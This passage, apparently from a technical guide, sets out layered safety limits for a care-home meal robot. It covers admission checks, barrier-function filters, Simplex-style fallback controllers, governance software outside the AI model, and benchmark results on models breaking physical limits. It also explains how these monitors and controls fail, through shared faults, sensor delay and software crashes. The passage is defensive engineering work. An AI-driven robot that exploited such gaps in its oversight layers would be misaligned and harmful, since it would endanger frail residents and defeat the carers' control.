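Even after publication, ISO 25785-1 will not cover a care home, because it applies only to industrial workplaces. For other places it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. The meal robot stays upright on its wheels without power, so ISO 25785-1 would not cover it even in a factory. If the home replaced the robot with a humanoid, the manager would have to ask the manufacturer for evidence of what it does when it loses power beside a resident.

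## How the limits change with place and situation

The right limits for the meal robot depend on where it is and what is going on there. Driving at 0.8 m/s is reasonable in an empty corridor but not in a full dining room. The robot therefore needs a set of limits for each situation, a way to recognise the current situation, and rules for switching between sets.

### What changes the risk

The limits usually depend most on who is nearby. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a technical report on robots in public areas, including hospital corridors, defines a bystander as anyone near the robot who is uninvolved, inattentive, unprotected or untrained. A carer who works with the meal robot every day is trained and usually attentive, but a resident with dementia may fit all four descriptions. The number of people nearby is therefore a poor guide to how strict the limits should be, since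 one confused resident on her feet may need more room than five carers.

| What varies | Why it matters | Limits to change |
|---|---|---|
| Who is present | An unsteady or confused person may turn, stop or grab without warning | Speed, distance, autonomy level |
| Sight lines | Someone can step out within the robot's stopping distance | Speed at doors and corners |
| Floor and slope | The robot takes longer to stop on wet floors and downhill | Speed, height of the load |
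| Lighting | Cameras lose detail, and people may not notice the robot | Arm use, warning lights |
| Fragile or hazardous equipment | A light touch can tip a pump or pinch an oxygen tube | Clearance, forbidden zones |
| Radio coverage | A distant supervisor cannot watch the robot or stop it | Autonomy level |
| Time for help to arrive | A small problem has longer to become a large one | What the robot carries, which tasks it starts |

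These factors can lengthen the robot's stop much more together than separately. On a level, dry floor, the meal robot brakes at 2 m/s² and stops from 0.8 m/s in 0.16 m. Going down a wheelchair ramp with a slope of 1 in 12 reduces its braking by about 0.8 m/s² and lengthens the stop to 0.27 m. A level, soapy floor with a friction coefficient of 0.1 limits braking to about 1 m/s² and lengthens the stop to 0.32 m. On a soapy ramp, only about 0.16 m/s² of braking remains, and the robot slides almost 2 m. The home should therefore keep the robot off wet ramps altogether. Setting separate speed limits for ramps and wet floors and applying the lower one would not account for their combined effect.

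How long help takes to arrive varies most between day and night. A carer might reach a spilt drink in 30 seconds at lunchtime but take five minutes at night, when two people cover the whole building. The home could let the robot carry only sealed drinks after 9 pm.

### Rules for robots on pavements

Legislators already tie robots' limits to place, though they use few of these factors. The Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* section sets a speed limit for pavements and crossings. The West Virginia Legislature sets separate limits for pavements and roads. According to Japan's economy ministry, METI, a walking-pace limit for small delivery robots came into force there on 1 April 2023. The other figures below come from Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians* and Queen Mary University of London's 2020 comparison, *US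 States That Have Legalized Personal Delivery Devices*.

| Jurisdiction | Speed limit on pavements | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6 km/h | Size limits; a person controls the robot remotely |
| Washington state | 10 km/h (6 mph) | 54 kg (120 lb) |
| Virginia | 16 km/h (10 mph) | Roads only if there is no usable pavement and traffic is limited to 25 mph |
| Pennsylvania | 19 km/h (12 mph) | 249 kg (550 lb) |
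| West Virginia | 19 km/h (12 mph) | 32 km/h (20 mph) on roads; an operator monitors or controls the robot |

A robot at Pennsylvania's weight and speed limits has 18 times the kinetic energy of one at Washington's. The differences probably owe more to politics than to physics, since pedestrians are equally vulnerable in both states. Some limits are also loosening. Louisiana's *HB No. 606*, which the legislature has passed, lets delivery robots use the shoulders and cycle lanes of roads with speed limits of up to 55 mph, up from 35 mph. METI has compiled industry proposals for a medium-sized robot that would travel at up to 20 km/h along the left side of the road.

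A statewide speed limit cannot take account of crowds. Virginia's limit of 16 km/h is the same on a deserted path at dawn and outside a school when children are leaving. West Virginia also forbids local authorities to restrict the hours or zones in which the robots operate, so a town there could not keep them away from crowded places at busy times.

Cities that can regulate delivery robots have often banned them. Moe and Andrews, in *Make Room for Robots*, list Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson among those that keep the robots off pavements and cycle lanes. In Chicago, more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the use of delivery robots by mid-April 2026. Over a quarter of them also reported incidents, including collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs. Los Angeles instead wrote detailed rules on speed, weight, signs and data sharing.

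Detailed rules cost money to administer. Miami-Dade County officials proposed speed limits and restrictions on idling and on where robots may go, according to Cabrera's *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County* (2026). The plan stalled three weeks later because it would cost more than its fees would bring in, which the county code forbids, according to Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026).

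International standards for robots in public spaces are incomplete. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* argues that the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. ISO's planned 4448 series is meant for robots that operate around them. Its central measure is the "shy distance", the minimum gap a robot must try to keep from bystanders. A local authority sets this distance, and other rules use multiples of it. In ISO's examples, a robot may pass another robot at half the shy distance but may have to stay three shy distances behind a person it is following. The larger gap makes sense because someone walking ahead cannot see the robot and may stop suddenly.

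With this scheme, a care home could change one number for a whole wing and let the other distances follow. That number is a target and doesn't guarantee safety, so the protective distance still has to set the minimum. Most of the series is also unfinished. The part on how a robot anticipates risks at middle distance, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, is still a working group's draft.

### Checks before and during a task

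The care home's table gives the permitted autonomy levels for each situation, but it does not show which situation the robot is in. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns that check to runtime admission, which determines whether a requested capability may run under current conditions. The table below applies the six parts of runtime admission to a lunch for room 12.

| What the system checks | For the lunch in room 12 |
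|---|---|
| Task and capability | The closed tray weighs 1.2 kg, which the arm can hold at full reach |
| Identity, configuration and health | The scanner works, and someone has tested the brakes since the last hard knock |
| Surroundings and people | The corridor is dry, with one resident near the lift |
| Permission and supervision | A carer is free to watch the robot and approve the soup |
| Monitoring, protection and fallback | The bumper responds, and the route has places to park |
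| Evidence | The robot has the same software and gripper as in the tests |

The system then allows, restricts, denies or escalates the request. It might limit the robot to 0.3 m/s because of the resident near the lift, deny the request if a scanner has failed, or refer a doubtful floor sensor reading to a carer. It also denies the request if the robot has a new gripper, even a better one, until someone repeats the tests.

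The robot must keep making these checks after it passes the kitchen door, because a carer who was free at 12.10 may be helping someone off the floor at 12.14. For each condition it monitors, the system needs a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and a person responsible for resolving the problem. For example, a badge could send a signal every second while the carer is within five metres. If two signals in a row were missing, the robot would have two seconds to stop clear of the handrail, and the shift leader would decide who takes over.

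Safety margins can also shrink gradually. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists repeated replanning, longer task times and more frequent interventions as signs of this. If lunch deliveries to one wing take nine minutes instead of six for a week, something there has changed, even if they all arrive.

Escalation works only if someone is available to respond. Moe and Andrews describe a power cut that put out traffic signals in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis treated the dark signals as four-way stops, as the rules require, but also asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests overwhelmed the staff, and cars stopped in the road. Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages, and people had to retrieve 64 of the cars by hand. A care home with several robots could have the same problem, because a power cut would make them all ask for help just when the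 carers were busiest. The admission check should therefore count the requests already waiting and refuse new deliveries when there are too many.

### Detecting an exit from the operating domain

A robot among people will sometimes leave its operating domain, however good its planning. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) assumes the same of automated vehicles and splits the safety argument into three claims: the vehicle classifies each condition correctly, recognises from those conditions when it has left its domain, and then carries out the right manoeuvre. The argument fails if any one claim is false, so the home should test each separately.

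The same work suggests tracking how often a detector misses heavy snow. For the meal robot, the equivalent is how often it misses a wet floor. If it comes to a freshly mopped stretch twice a day and misses one in 20, it drives onto an undetected wet floor about 37 times a year.

Some boundaries are easy to monitor, such as the edge of the map, the time of day or the strength of the radio signal, but the limits of learned vision are harder. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, notes that a system's stated boundaries do not always match those of the data its learned parts depend on. A well-lit dining room may be inside the meal robot's domain, yet its person detector may never have been trained on images of someone lying back in a wheelchair under a blanket. The robot needs one monitor for the stated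 conditions and another that compares its camera images with the training data.

Ideally, the robot detects the boundary before crossing it. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors for automated vehicles that detect an approaching limit and reduce what the vehicle does before normal operation becomes unsafe. Wheel slip cannot give this warning because it happens only once the wheels are on the water. If the robot is moving at 0.8 m/s and its software needs one second to confirm a wet patch, a forward sensor must detect the water at least 1.04 m ahead for the robot to stop before reaching it. A cheaper solution is for the cleaner to close the corridor on the robot's map before mopping.

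Suppose the robot slips for two seconds before it detects the water. By then it has driven 1.6 m onto the wet floor. Because its braking is halved, the 1.24 m that its software keeps from an approaching person is 0.8 m too short. If nobody was there, the delivery looks ordinary in the log. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes the same problem for vehicles. A vehicle that has left its domain without detecting it may still drive normally but be unable to make its safe stop, so if a fault then occurs, the outcome may depend on luck. The home should record late detections as near misses even when no harm follows.

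The late response also has to suit the new conditions. Hard braking could make the wheels lock and slide, so the robot should slow gently, avoid sharp turns and alert a carer. Once it has parked, its wheels no longer slip and the warning signal disappears, but the floor is still wet. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* permits work to resume only after the cause has gone and the robot's authority has been renewed. Here, the robot must wait until the cleaner reopens the corridor.

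### The meal robot in four places

The home might set the following limits, which are illustrative.

| Place | Speed | Distance from people | Arm | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor at night | 0.8 m/s, or 0.3 m/s at open doors | 1.24 m at full speed | Folded | 3 |
| Full dining room | 0.3 m/s, in a marked lane | 0.65 m | Folded; carers lift off the trays | 2 |
| Lift | 0.3 m/s | Nobody else inside; 0.65 m outside | Folded | 1 to enter, 2 across the sill |
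| Private bedroom | 0.15 m/s near the resident | 0.5 m from the base, and from her face to the arm | Slow, over the table only | 2 to drive in, 1 to put down soup |

The corridor is the only one of the four where the robot works with no human involved. It still stays below its top speed of 1 m/s, because a half-awake resident may not notice it in dim light and help is far away. If a resident comes out, no carer is there to watch the robot pass her, so it stops clear of the handrail, lets her go by and messages the night staff, who will probably want to know that she is up.

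In the dining room, the robot cannot go between the tables at any speed. An aisle 1.2 m wide leaves 0.35 m on each side of it, but the protective distance is still 0.36 m even as its speed approaches zero, because a person can walk 0.16 m during the robot's reaction time and the measurement allowances add 0.2 m. The robot keeps to a chair-free lane about 1.3 m wide along the wall while a carer watches. Its arm stays folded because there are too many faces and elbows at its height.

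The lift is too small for the robot to keep its distance from a passenger, so the robot must travel alone. Slowing down at the sill would add risk, because crossing the 0.6 m takes two seconds at 0.3 m/s but four at 0.15 m/s, and the doors may start to close. The metal car can block the radio, so a carer has to watch from the doorway instead of on a screen. The upper floor has the same gap at its sill, so a second carer has to be waiting there, and the admission check should confirm that the second carer is in place before the robot enters the lift.

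The speed limit is lowest in the bedroom because the robot could trap the resident's leg against the bed frame. With the foam bumper, the clamping limit for the lower leg allows 0.18 m/s. The robot stops half a metre away and reaches out to the table, so the 1.4 kg limit for a fully extended arm applies. A carer supervises from the door rather than remotely, even where the radio works well, because a camera feed from a bedroom would be an intrusion.

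### How much autonomy people want at home

People's preferences also vary with the task. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to rank four versions of a home robot: one that was fully autonomous, one that acted by itself after learning from its owner's demonstrations, one that a professional steered remotely, and one that the owner steered.

For watering plants and fetching the post, participants preferred the two versions that acted on their own. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often chose to steer the robot themselves. They overwhelmingly chose to do so for preparing a snack for a child with allergies and for fetching medication, where the fully autonomous version came last.

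The survey also measured how much control people felt they would have, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model estimates were 3.4 for the robot they steered, 2.5 for the one they taught and 1.5 for the fully autonomous one. Involving an outsider lowered the score more than autonomy did. In a care home, requiring a carer's approval makes the soup safer but gives another person control over the resident's lunch. The resident may feel more in control if she decides whether the robot comes in and where it puts the tray.

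The participants were all aged 18 to 34 and judged the robots from descriptions, so the results only hint at what residents want. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use but also studied young adults. Its 52 participants cleaned a virtual apartment in groups of four, with one playing the human and three playing robots. In interviews afterwards, some wanted robots to do routine work alone, and several wanted them to ask before unfamiliar tasks. Many preferred a robot that starts with little autonomy and gains more as it learns their habits. Some wanted to bar it from certain areas, and one compared a robot entering the bedroom to being watched.

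Most people said they preferred to stay in charge, but players in the robot roles led an average of 5.3 planning conversations per session, while players in the human roles led 4.2. Because people played the robots, this shows how readily someone defers to a capable partner, but a meal robot may not deserve the same deference.

A resident's wishes can work as one more permitted set in the envelope, which can remove options but not add them. She can bar the robot from her room, but her confidence in it does not make it safe for the robot to handle soup unsupervised. Some residents would reasonably object that they pour their own tea every day and can judge this risk for themselves. The home could let such a resident approve the robot's handling of her own soup, which would keep the level at 1 and change only who gives the approval.

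Ignoring people's preferences can also weaken safety. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Menon explains that people may ignore or switch off an assistive robot that interrupts too often or comes too close, and its safety warnings then have no effect. If the meal robot offers juice eight times a day, for example, the resident may ignore its warning that the soup is hot. Menon suggests that a robot that is losing goodwill should drop or delay its less important messages and approach more slowly.

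### Tightening at once and relaxing later

A robot near the boundary between two situations may switch rapidly between them. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* gives the example of a vehicle that is outside its operational design domain when the radio delay exceeds 250 milliseconds. If the delay hovers around that figure, the vehicle repeatedly leaves and re-enters the domain.

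The meal robot has a similar threshold two metres from a resident, where it slows to 0.3 m/s. If a resident stands at that distance and small measurement errors put half of the scanner's ten readings per second on each side of the threshold, the speed limit changes about five times a second on average. The robot lurches, the soup slops about, and the resident cannot tell whether the robot is coming or stopping. Rapid changes of autonomy level are worse, because the robot and the carer may each rely on the other to act.

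Engineers usually use two distance thresholds. The robot slows as soon as a reading is under 2 m and speeds up only when the distance has stayed above 2.3 m for several seconds. The delay applies only to speeding up, because waiting wastes just a few seconds, whereas slowing too late can break someone's hip.

The delay should depend on how long a person can stay hidden. A resident walking at 0.5 m/s behind a linen trolley 1 m long is out of the scanner's view for two seconds, or longer if she pauses. A five-second delay covers most such cases. Travelling at 0.3 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s for those five seconds makes the robot about three seconds late, or about half a minute late if it meets ten people.

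When a limit tightens, the new limit applies immediately, but the robot can brake at its normal rate rather than as hard as possible, taking a quarter of a second to slow from 0.8 m/s to 0.3 m/s. If the permitted level drops from 3 to 2 with no carer watching, the robot has to use its fallback, because level 2 requires one.

Some limits should not relax on a timer. The robot can return to its usual speed once a corridor has been clear for five seconds, but if a knock has tilted its scanner, a person has to check the scanner first. A timer can also hide a fault. If a dirty scanner keeps detecting someone who is not there, the timer keeps restarting and the robot moves slowly all day, which can look like normal caution. The robot should therefore alert a carer when a restriction has lasted much longer than usual for that place.

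## How the limits are enforced while the robot runs

The meal robot needs several layers of enforcement because no single layer can both interpret instructions and be simple enough to verify fully.

### One command, four layers

Suppose runtime admission has cleared the lunch delivery to room 12, and a resident is standing in the corridor ahead with a carer nearby. A learned model plans the delivery and proposes driving at 0.8 m/s. The permission check compares this with the envelope, which lets the robot pass a resident only while someone watches. The check confirms from the carer's badge signal that she is there and lowers the speed to 0.3 m/s. When the gap to the resident narrows to 0.65 m, the safety filter reduces the speed to 0.15 m/s.

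Meanwhile, an independent safety-rated controller compares the gap with the protective distance. "Safety-rated" means that engineers have shown how rarely the controller fails to act when it should. The controller does nothing on this trip, but if the filter had crashed and left the robot moving at 0.3 m/s, the controller would have stopped the wheels at 0.65 m.

| Layer | Information it uses | What it cannot establish |
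|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Camera images, the instruction, the objects in view | Whether its own answer is right |
| Permission check | The requested action, the recognised situation, who is supervising | Whether the sensors recognised the situation correctly |
| Safety filter | Positions, speeds and forbidden regions | Whether the errand makes sense |
| Safety-rated controller | Distances from its own scanner, wheel speed | Whether an obstacle is a resident or a trolley, and what the robot is carrying |

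If the kitchen loads the wrong tray, the filter and the safety-rated controller will let the robot deliver it, because the robot is moving at a safe speed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that dependable control cannot determine whether a goal is appropriate or authorised. *LEASH* (2026), which describes safety software for robots run by AI models, likewise notes that limits on force, speed and distance do not account for what an action means.

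The learned model can consider meaning, but its training may not make it safe. Vision-language-action models convert images and instructions into motor commands. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that existing methods of training them optimise only task performance and have no mechanism to enforce safety. Planning models can also misjudge how far a task has progressed. Hansen and Xu report that Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 assigned video frames to the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time, more often than the models they compared it with. The meal robot should therefore release a soup bowl only when its wrist force sensor confirms that the table is carrying the weight.

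### A margin that may shrink only slowly

A rule that stops the robot when someone is 0.5 m away acts too late, because the robot needs another 0.24 m to react and stop from 0.8 m/s. Many safety filters avoid this problem with a control barrier function, the kind of function h that Brunke and colleagues used to keep a cup of water from passing over a laptop. Here h is the margin left before the robot breaks the distance limit, and it must stay at or above zero. For a minimum distance of 0.5 m and a gap of d metres,

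h = d − 0.5

The filter permits only motions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a constant, so the maximum rate at which the margin may shrink is proportional to its size. If the robot always meets the condition, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

If the person stands still, the gap shrinks at the robot's approach speed v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes

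v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s from 1.5 m away and up to 0.3 m/s from 0.8 m. At 0.8 m, the filter allows a requested speed of 0.2 m/s and reduces a requested speed of 0.8 m/s to 0.3 m/s. The permission check can still impose a lower limit.

A larger α lets the robot keep its speed for longer but requires harder braking. A robot that follows the limit exactly has to decelerate at αv. At 1.0 m/s with α = 1, that is 1 m/s², half the meal robot's maximum braking on a dry floor. With α = 3 it would be 3 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, so the robot would overshoot even though the formula is correct. A soapy floor limits braking to about 1 m/s², so even α = 1 would leave no margin.

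### When the person walks towards the robot

The calculation changes if the person is also moving. If she walks towards the robot at speed v_h, the gap shrinks at v + v_h, and the robot's speed limit becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.5) − v_h

| Gap | Robot's limit if the person stands still | Robot's limit if she approaches at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | standstill |
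| 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | reverse at 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | standstill | reverse at 0.5 m/s |

The guarantee now holds only if the robot can back away. If another resident is behind it, the robot has to stay 1.0 m from the approaching resident, who crosses the 0.5 m line one second later. Reversing helps only briefly when someone walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, because its top speed is 1 m/s.

The guarantee also fails if the filter's speed limit is calculated as though she were standing still. If the robot starts 1.5 m from her, the margin follows dh/dt = −h − 0.5, which gives h = 1.5e^(−t) − 0.5. The margin reaches zero after 1.1 seconds, even though the robot stays within the speed limit throughout.

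At that moment, however, the robot has stopped. Stopping before contact is a more realistic guarantee than keeping a fixed distance, because the robot doesn't have to outrun anyone. The protective distance calculated earlier provides this guarantee for people who walk at up to 1.6 m/s, as long as the sensors detect them in time. The home can use 0.5 m as the filter's target and have the safety-rated controller enforce the protective distance. The two limits are compatible at speeds up to about 0.97 m/s, and the home already limits the robot to 0.8 m/s in an empty corridor. At 1.0 m/s they would conflict, because the filter permits that speed at a gap of 1.5 m, while the protective distance is 1.51 m.

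### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers can leave the learned controller's commands unchanged until danger is close, then switch to a simpler controller. Qin and colleagues credit this idea to the Simplex architecture, in which a thoroughly verified controller can override a less verified one that performs better. The meal robot's simple controller might only brake in a straight line. A monitor has to switch to it while the robot still has enough room to stop.

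Suppose the robot is approaching a stationary person at 0.8 m/s and must stay at least 0.5 m away. The monitor can wait until the gap is 0.74 m before switching to the simple controller, which brakes at 2 m/s². The barrier filter starts slowing the robot at 1.3 m and never decelerates it at more than 0.8 m/s². The soup's surface tilts by about 5 degrees with the filter and 11 degrees with the switch. But 1.2 seconds after passing the 1.3 m mark, a robot using the switch has stopped at 0.5 m, while one using the filter is still 0.74 m away and moving slowly closer.

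The switch is easier to verify than the filter because engineers have to check only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, however large the learned model is. The filter needs an accurate model of how each command changes the margin, which is easy to obtain for a wheeled base but much harder for an arm carrying a bowl of liquid. The filter can also leave the robot with no permitted command, for example when residents are approaching from both sides.

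The simple controller has to suit the robot's current state. Braking in a straight line works in a dry corridor but not on a soapy ramp, and a humanoid needs a controller that can keep it balanced. The meal robot should use the filter for routine adjustments and the switch for emergencies, including a crash of the filter. The safety-rated controller is one such switch.

*ShieldVLA* applies a similar idea during training. A learned program estimates whether the robot can still continue safely from its current state. Training rewards only task progress when the robot can continue safely, and rewards recovery near unsafe states. A model trained this way should need fewer corrections, but it still needs an independent check because the learned safety estimate can be wrong.

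### How well AI models judge physical danger

The lower layers would need to intervene less often if AI models judged danger reliably. In September 2025, Jindal and colleagues measured how well models do this with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark based on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals and on the limits of particular robots. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller models from the same three families.

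| Part of ASIMOV-2.0 | What the model has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Injury: 319 written scenarios | Identify the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action | The three largest models averaged 92.3% on the type of injury; the top score for judging an action's effect was 74% |
| Video: 287 generated clips | Detect a risk and find the last moment to intervene | Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.5 seconds of the human answer in 56% of clips |
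| Constraints: 164 generated images | Point only to objects that the robot's written limits allow | No model broke the limits in fewer than 30% of cases |

The models were better at recognising a described danger than at judging what to do about it, and a robot has to do both. They were also worse at recognising danger in videos than in text, with an accuracy gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Smaller models generally scored lower, and a robot may have to rely on a small onboard model when its network connection fails.

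Training partly fixed the constraint failures. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 images with worked reasoning. The model had to list every object and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. They also penalised answers that pointed to a forbidden object. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of the models tested, and its reasoning was half as long. Because the training and test images came from the same process, the improvement may be smaller in a real kitchen.

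Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a successor to ASIMOV-2.0, with Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. It tests how a model directs a robot, whereas ASIMOV-2.0 tests how a model answers questions about dangerous situations. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). For example, a model directing the meal robot should refuse to lower a bowl onto a resident's hand, recognise that a tray will not fit on the table, and ask a carer which of two residents called Margaret ordered the soup.

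The announcement gives no ASIMOV-Agentic scores, which are in a separate safety report, according to Utomo (2026). That review, *Gemini Robotics 2*, comes from a software company and reproduces Google's published results on two other safety tests. Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 97.9% on following safety instructions, up from 47.2% for ER 1.6, and 93.0% on detecting people at 1 m, up from 51.1%. Of two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 scored 95.9% on instructions and 77.1% on detecting people, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4% and 83.4%. These percentages are not comparable with those from ASIMOV-2.0, but they suggest that following written limits is now a much smaller problem than detecting nearby people.

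A score of 93% is too low for the model to be the meal robot's last safeguard. If every error were a missed person, the model would fail seven times in 100, which would meet only the lowest safety integrity level. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written before ER 2, described the stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare. This restriction probably covers serving hot soup to frail residents.

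ER 2 is also no longer part of the newest release. On 10 November, Parada (2026) announced a new action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* and described it as more dexterous, more reliable and safer. A robot with a perfect benchmark score would still need permission to work in the home, since Eide and Holt point out that ASIMOV-Agentic does not cover what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

### Governance outside the model

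Qin and colleagues argue that the rules should be in software outside the AI model. A care home could then inspect or change the rules without retraining the model, and keep them when it switched to a new one. In their April 2026 design, the model can only request skills from a fixed list. Each skill has a machine-readable description of its preconditions, risk level, required permissions and undo procedure.

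A request to use a skill passes through two checks. The first determines whether the robot may use the skill in its current setting, and the second compares details such as speed and force with the current rules. While the skill runs, a monitor compares the sensor readings with the rules. If something goes wrong, a recovery manager can retry, return the robot to an earlier safe state or call a human. The system logs every decision.

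Qin and colleagues prove that no request can bypass the two checks. The proof assumes that the motors accept commands only from the governance software, so it would not apply to a robot with a forgotten service port or a joystick wired straight to the wheels.

Qin and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each method with a simulated arm on a mobile base. In about half the trials, the robot attempted something it had no permission to do. In the others, a rule was broken after the action had started, for example because a person came too close. They also built their own versions of two published systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which check plans before the robot acts.

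| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during the action | Violations after which the robot carried on unsafely | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules checked beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style check | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
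| RoboGuard-style check | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full governance | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The 61.3% detection rate is little evidence of how a real robot would perform, because it largely reflects probabilities the experimenters chose. They set the chance of detecting a violation to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the simulated environment, and these values average 0.6. When they raised the chance to 1.0 in every environment, detection rose to 96.4%. The methods without a monitor scored zero because they cannot detect anything after an action starts. The system did not reject any legitimate requests, but Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's unusually clear line between permitted and forbidden actions.

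The monitor detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it used the signal for this in just one of the four settings. A care home would need that signal on all the time.

Tests that removed one component at a time are more informative. Removing the first check lowered the share of unauthorised actions blocked from 97.2% to 50.9%, and removing the second lowered it to 56.7%, so each check caught many unauthorised actions that the other missed. Removing the recovery manager lowered the share of successful recoveries from 93.0% to 31.1%.

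Together, the two checks also took less than a millionth of a second in 99% of cases. Qin and colleagues estimate that passing messages between programs on a real robot would add 0.1 to 0.5 milliseconds per call, well below the 10 to 100 milliseconds of a typical navigation control cycle. But they concede that the design fits poorly with a learned model that turns images directly into continuous motion, because there are no separate skill requests to check. For such models, the limits would have to apply to the motion itself, as they do in a barrier filter.

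*LEASH* combines safety gates with a safety policy shared by all the planning models. In tests covering 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot, it made all the planners safer without reducing task success. Results in simulation and on the physical robot differed when people were present, so a care home should not rely on simulated results for its corridors.

### How enforcement fails

A barrier filter is only as accurate as its measurements. If the scanner overestimates the gap by 0.2 m, the robot stops 0.3 m from a resident while the filter calculates that it is 0.5 m away. Engineers can allow for a known error by subtracting it from h. That correction doesn't help when the sensors miss a resident, because the filter then has no gap to calculate. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* states that formal guarantees hold only under their assumptions. The hardest assumption to meet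 here is that the sensors detect every person.

Delay has a similar effect. If the robot moves at 0.8 m/s towards a resident walking towards it at 0.5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 13 cm in a tenth of a second. The filter should check the age of each measurement, subtract from the measured gap the distance that both could have covered since, and stop the robot if no new measurement arrives. A large AI model is often too slow for this work. According to Utomo, the streaming version of Gemini Robotics ER 2 accepts only one image per second. If a person approaches at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves at 0.8 m/s, the gap could shrink by 2.4 m between images. The model can still give an early warning, for example that a resident at the far end of the corridor looks unsteady.

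Layers protect less well if one fault can disable several of them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists shared software, communication, calibration and power as common causes. Suppose the permission check and the filter each miss one person in 100. If the misses are independent, both layers miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters, or about once every eight days at 1,200 encounters a day. But if a tenth of each layer's misses come from a smeared camera that both use, they fail together once in about 900 encounters, or more than once a day. The safety-rated controller therefore needs its own scanner, processor and power supply, and the scanner should not sit behind the same window as the camera.

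The enforcement software can also crash, and designers must choose whether the robot then stops or carries on unchecked. Qin and colleagues' system stops all action by default, which they acknowledge can cause failures when time is critical. The meal robot's fallback for finishing a lift crossing should therefore be stored in the simple controller, so that it still works after the enforcement software crashes.

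Too much caution is also a failure. If the permission check, the filter and the safety-rated controller each add 0.2 m to a minimum distance of 0.5 m, the total is 1.1 m. The robot then cannot pass a resident in a corridor that leaves 0.9 m between them, although the limits as written would allow it. Engineers should calculate the allowance once and make sure no layer adds it again.

Logging which layer intervened helps engineers distinguish normal caution from a malfunction. The filter may reasonably adjust the robot's speed hundreds of times a day, but the safety-rated controller should rarely have to act. If the controller stops the robot every lunchtime, either its limits are too strict or the filter is failing, and an engineer should find out which before anyone relaxes the limits.

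## How freedom is granted, widened and withdrawn

When the meal robot has worked well for months, someone has to decide whether carers can stop watching it. Levels of Earned Autonomy, a draft by the company Wybe Labs, sets out how to make and reverse that decision. It is the last of three layers in a scheme called ARC (Autonomous Robotics Compliance), which Eide and Holt described in September 2026.

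The first layer tests the AI model. Eide and Holt propose that a robot should not start even provisional work near residents until the model breaks its physical limits in fewer than 15% of test cases. A model that only just met this lenient threshold would depend heavily on the safety filter and the safety-rated controller. In the second layer, an independent body scores the complete robot in eight areas of ability. The third layer is permission to work at a particular site.

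### What a grant covers

The site operator and a named responsible person grant this permission to one identified robot, for one class of task at one site. Each grant has an autonomy level from A0 to A5. The examples below are illustrative.

| Level | Name in the draft | The meal round at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Teleoperated | A carer steers the robot throughout |
| A1 | Assisted execution | A carer directs each step and the robot helps to carry it out |
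| A2 | Supervised task autonomy | The robot does the round while a carer watches |
| A3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot works alone under set conditions and calls a carer when they no longer hold |
| A4 | Limited high autonomy | The robot also deals with most problems itself, inside its envelope |
| A5 | Open autonomy | The robot has no envelope and no supervisor |

No robot can qualify for A5. Eide and Holt deliberately left out a route to it because no available evidence could justify one.

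A grant is less detailed than the care home's own table of rules, because it gives the whole meal round a single level. At A2, a carer would have to watch the robot even in an empty corridor, where the table requires nobody to watch it. The home could avoid this by treating corridor driving and delivery to residents as two classes of task, since one robot may hold several grants at once.

Three other classifications affect the grant: human contact (C), environment (E) and learning mode (LM).

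| Class | Meaning | Effect on the grant |
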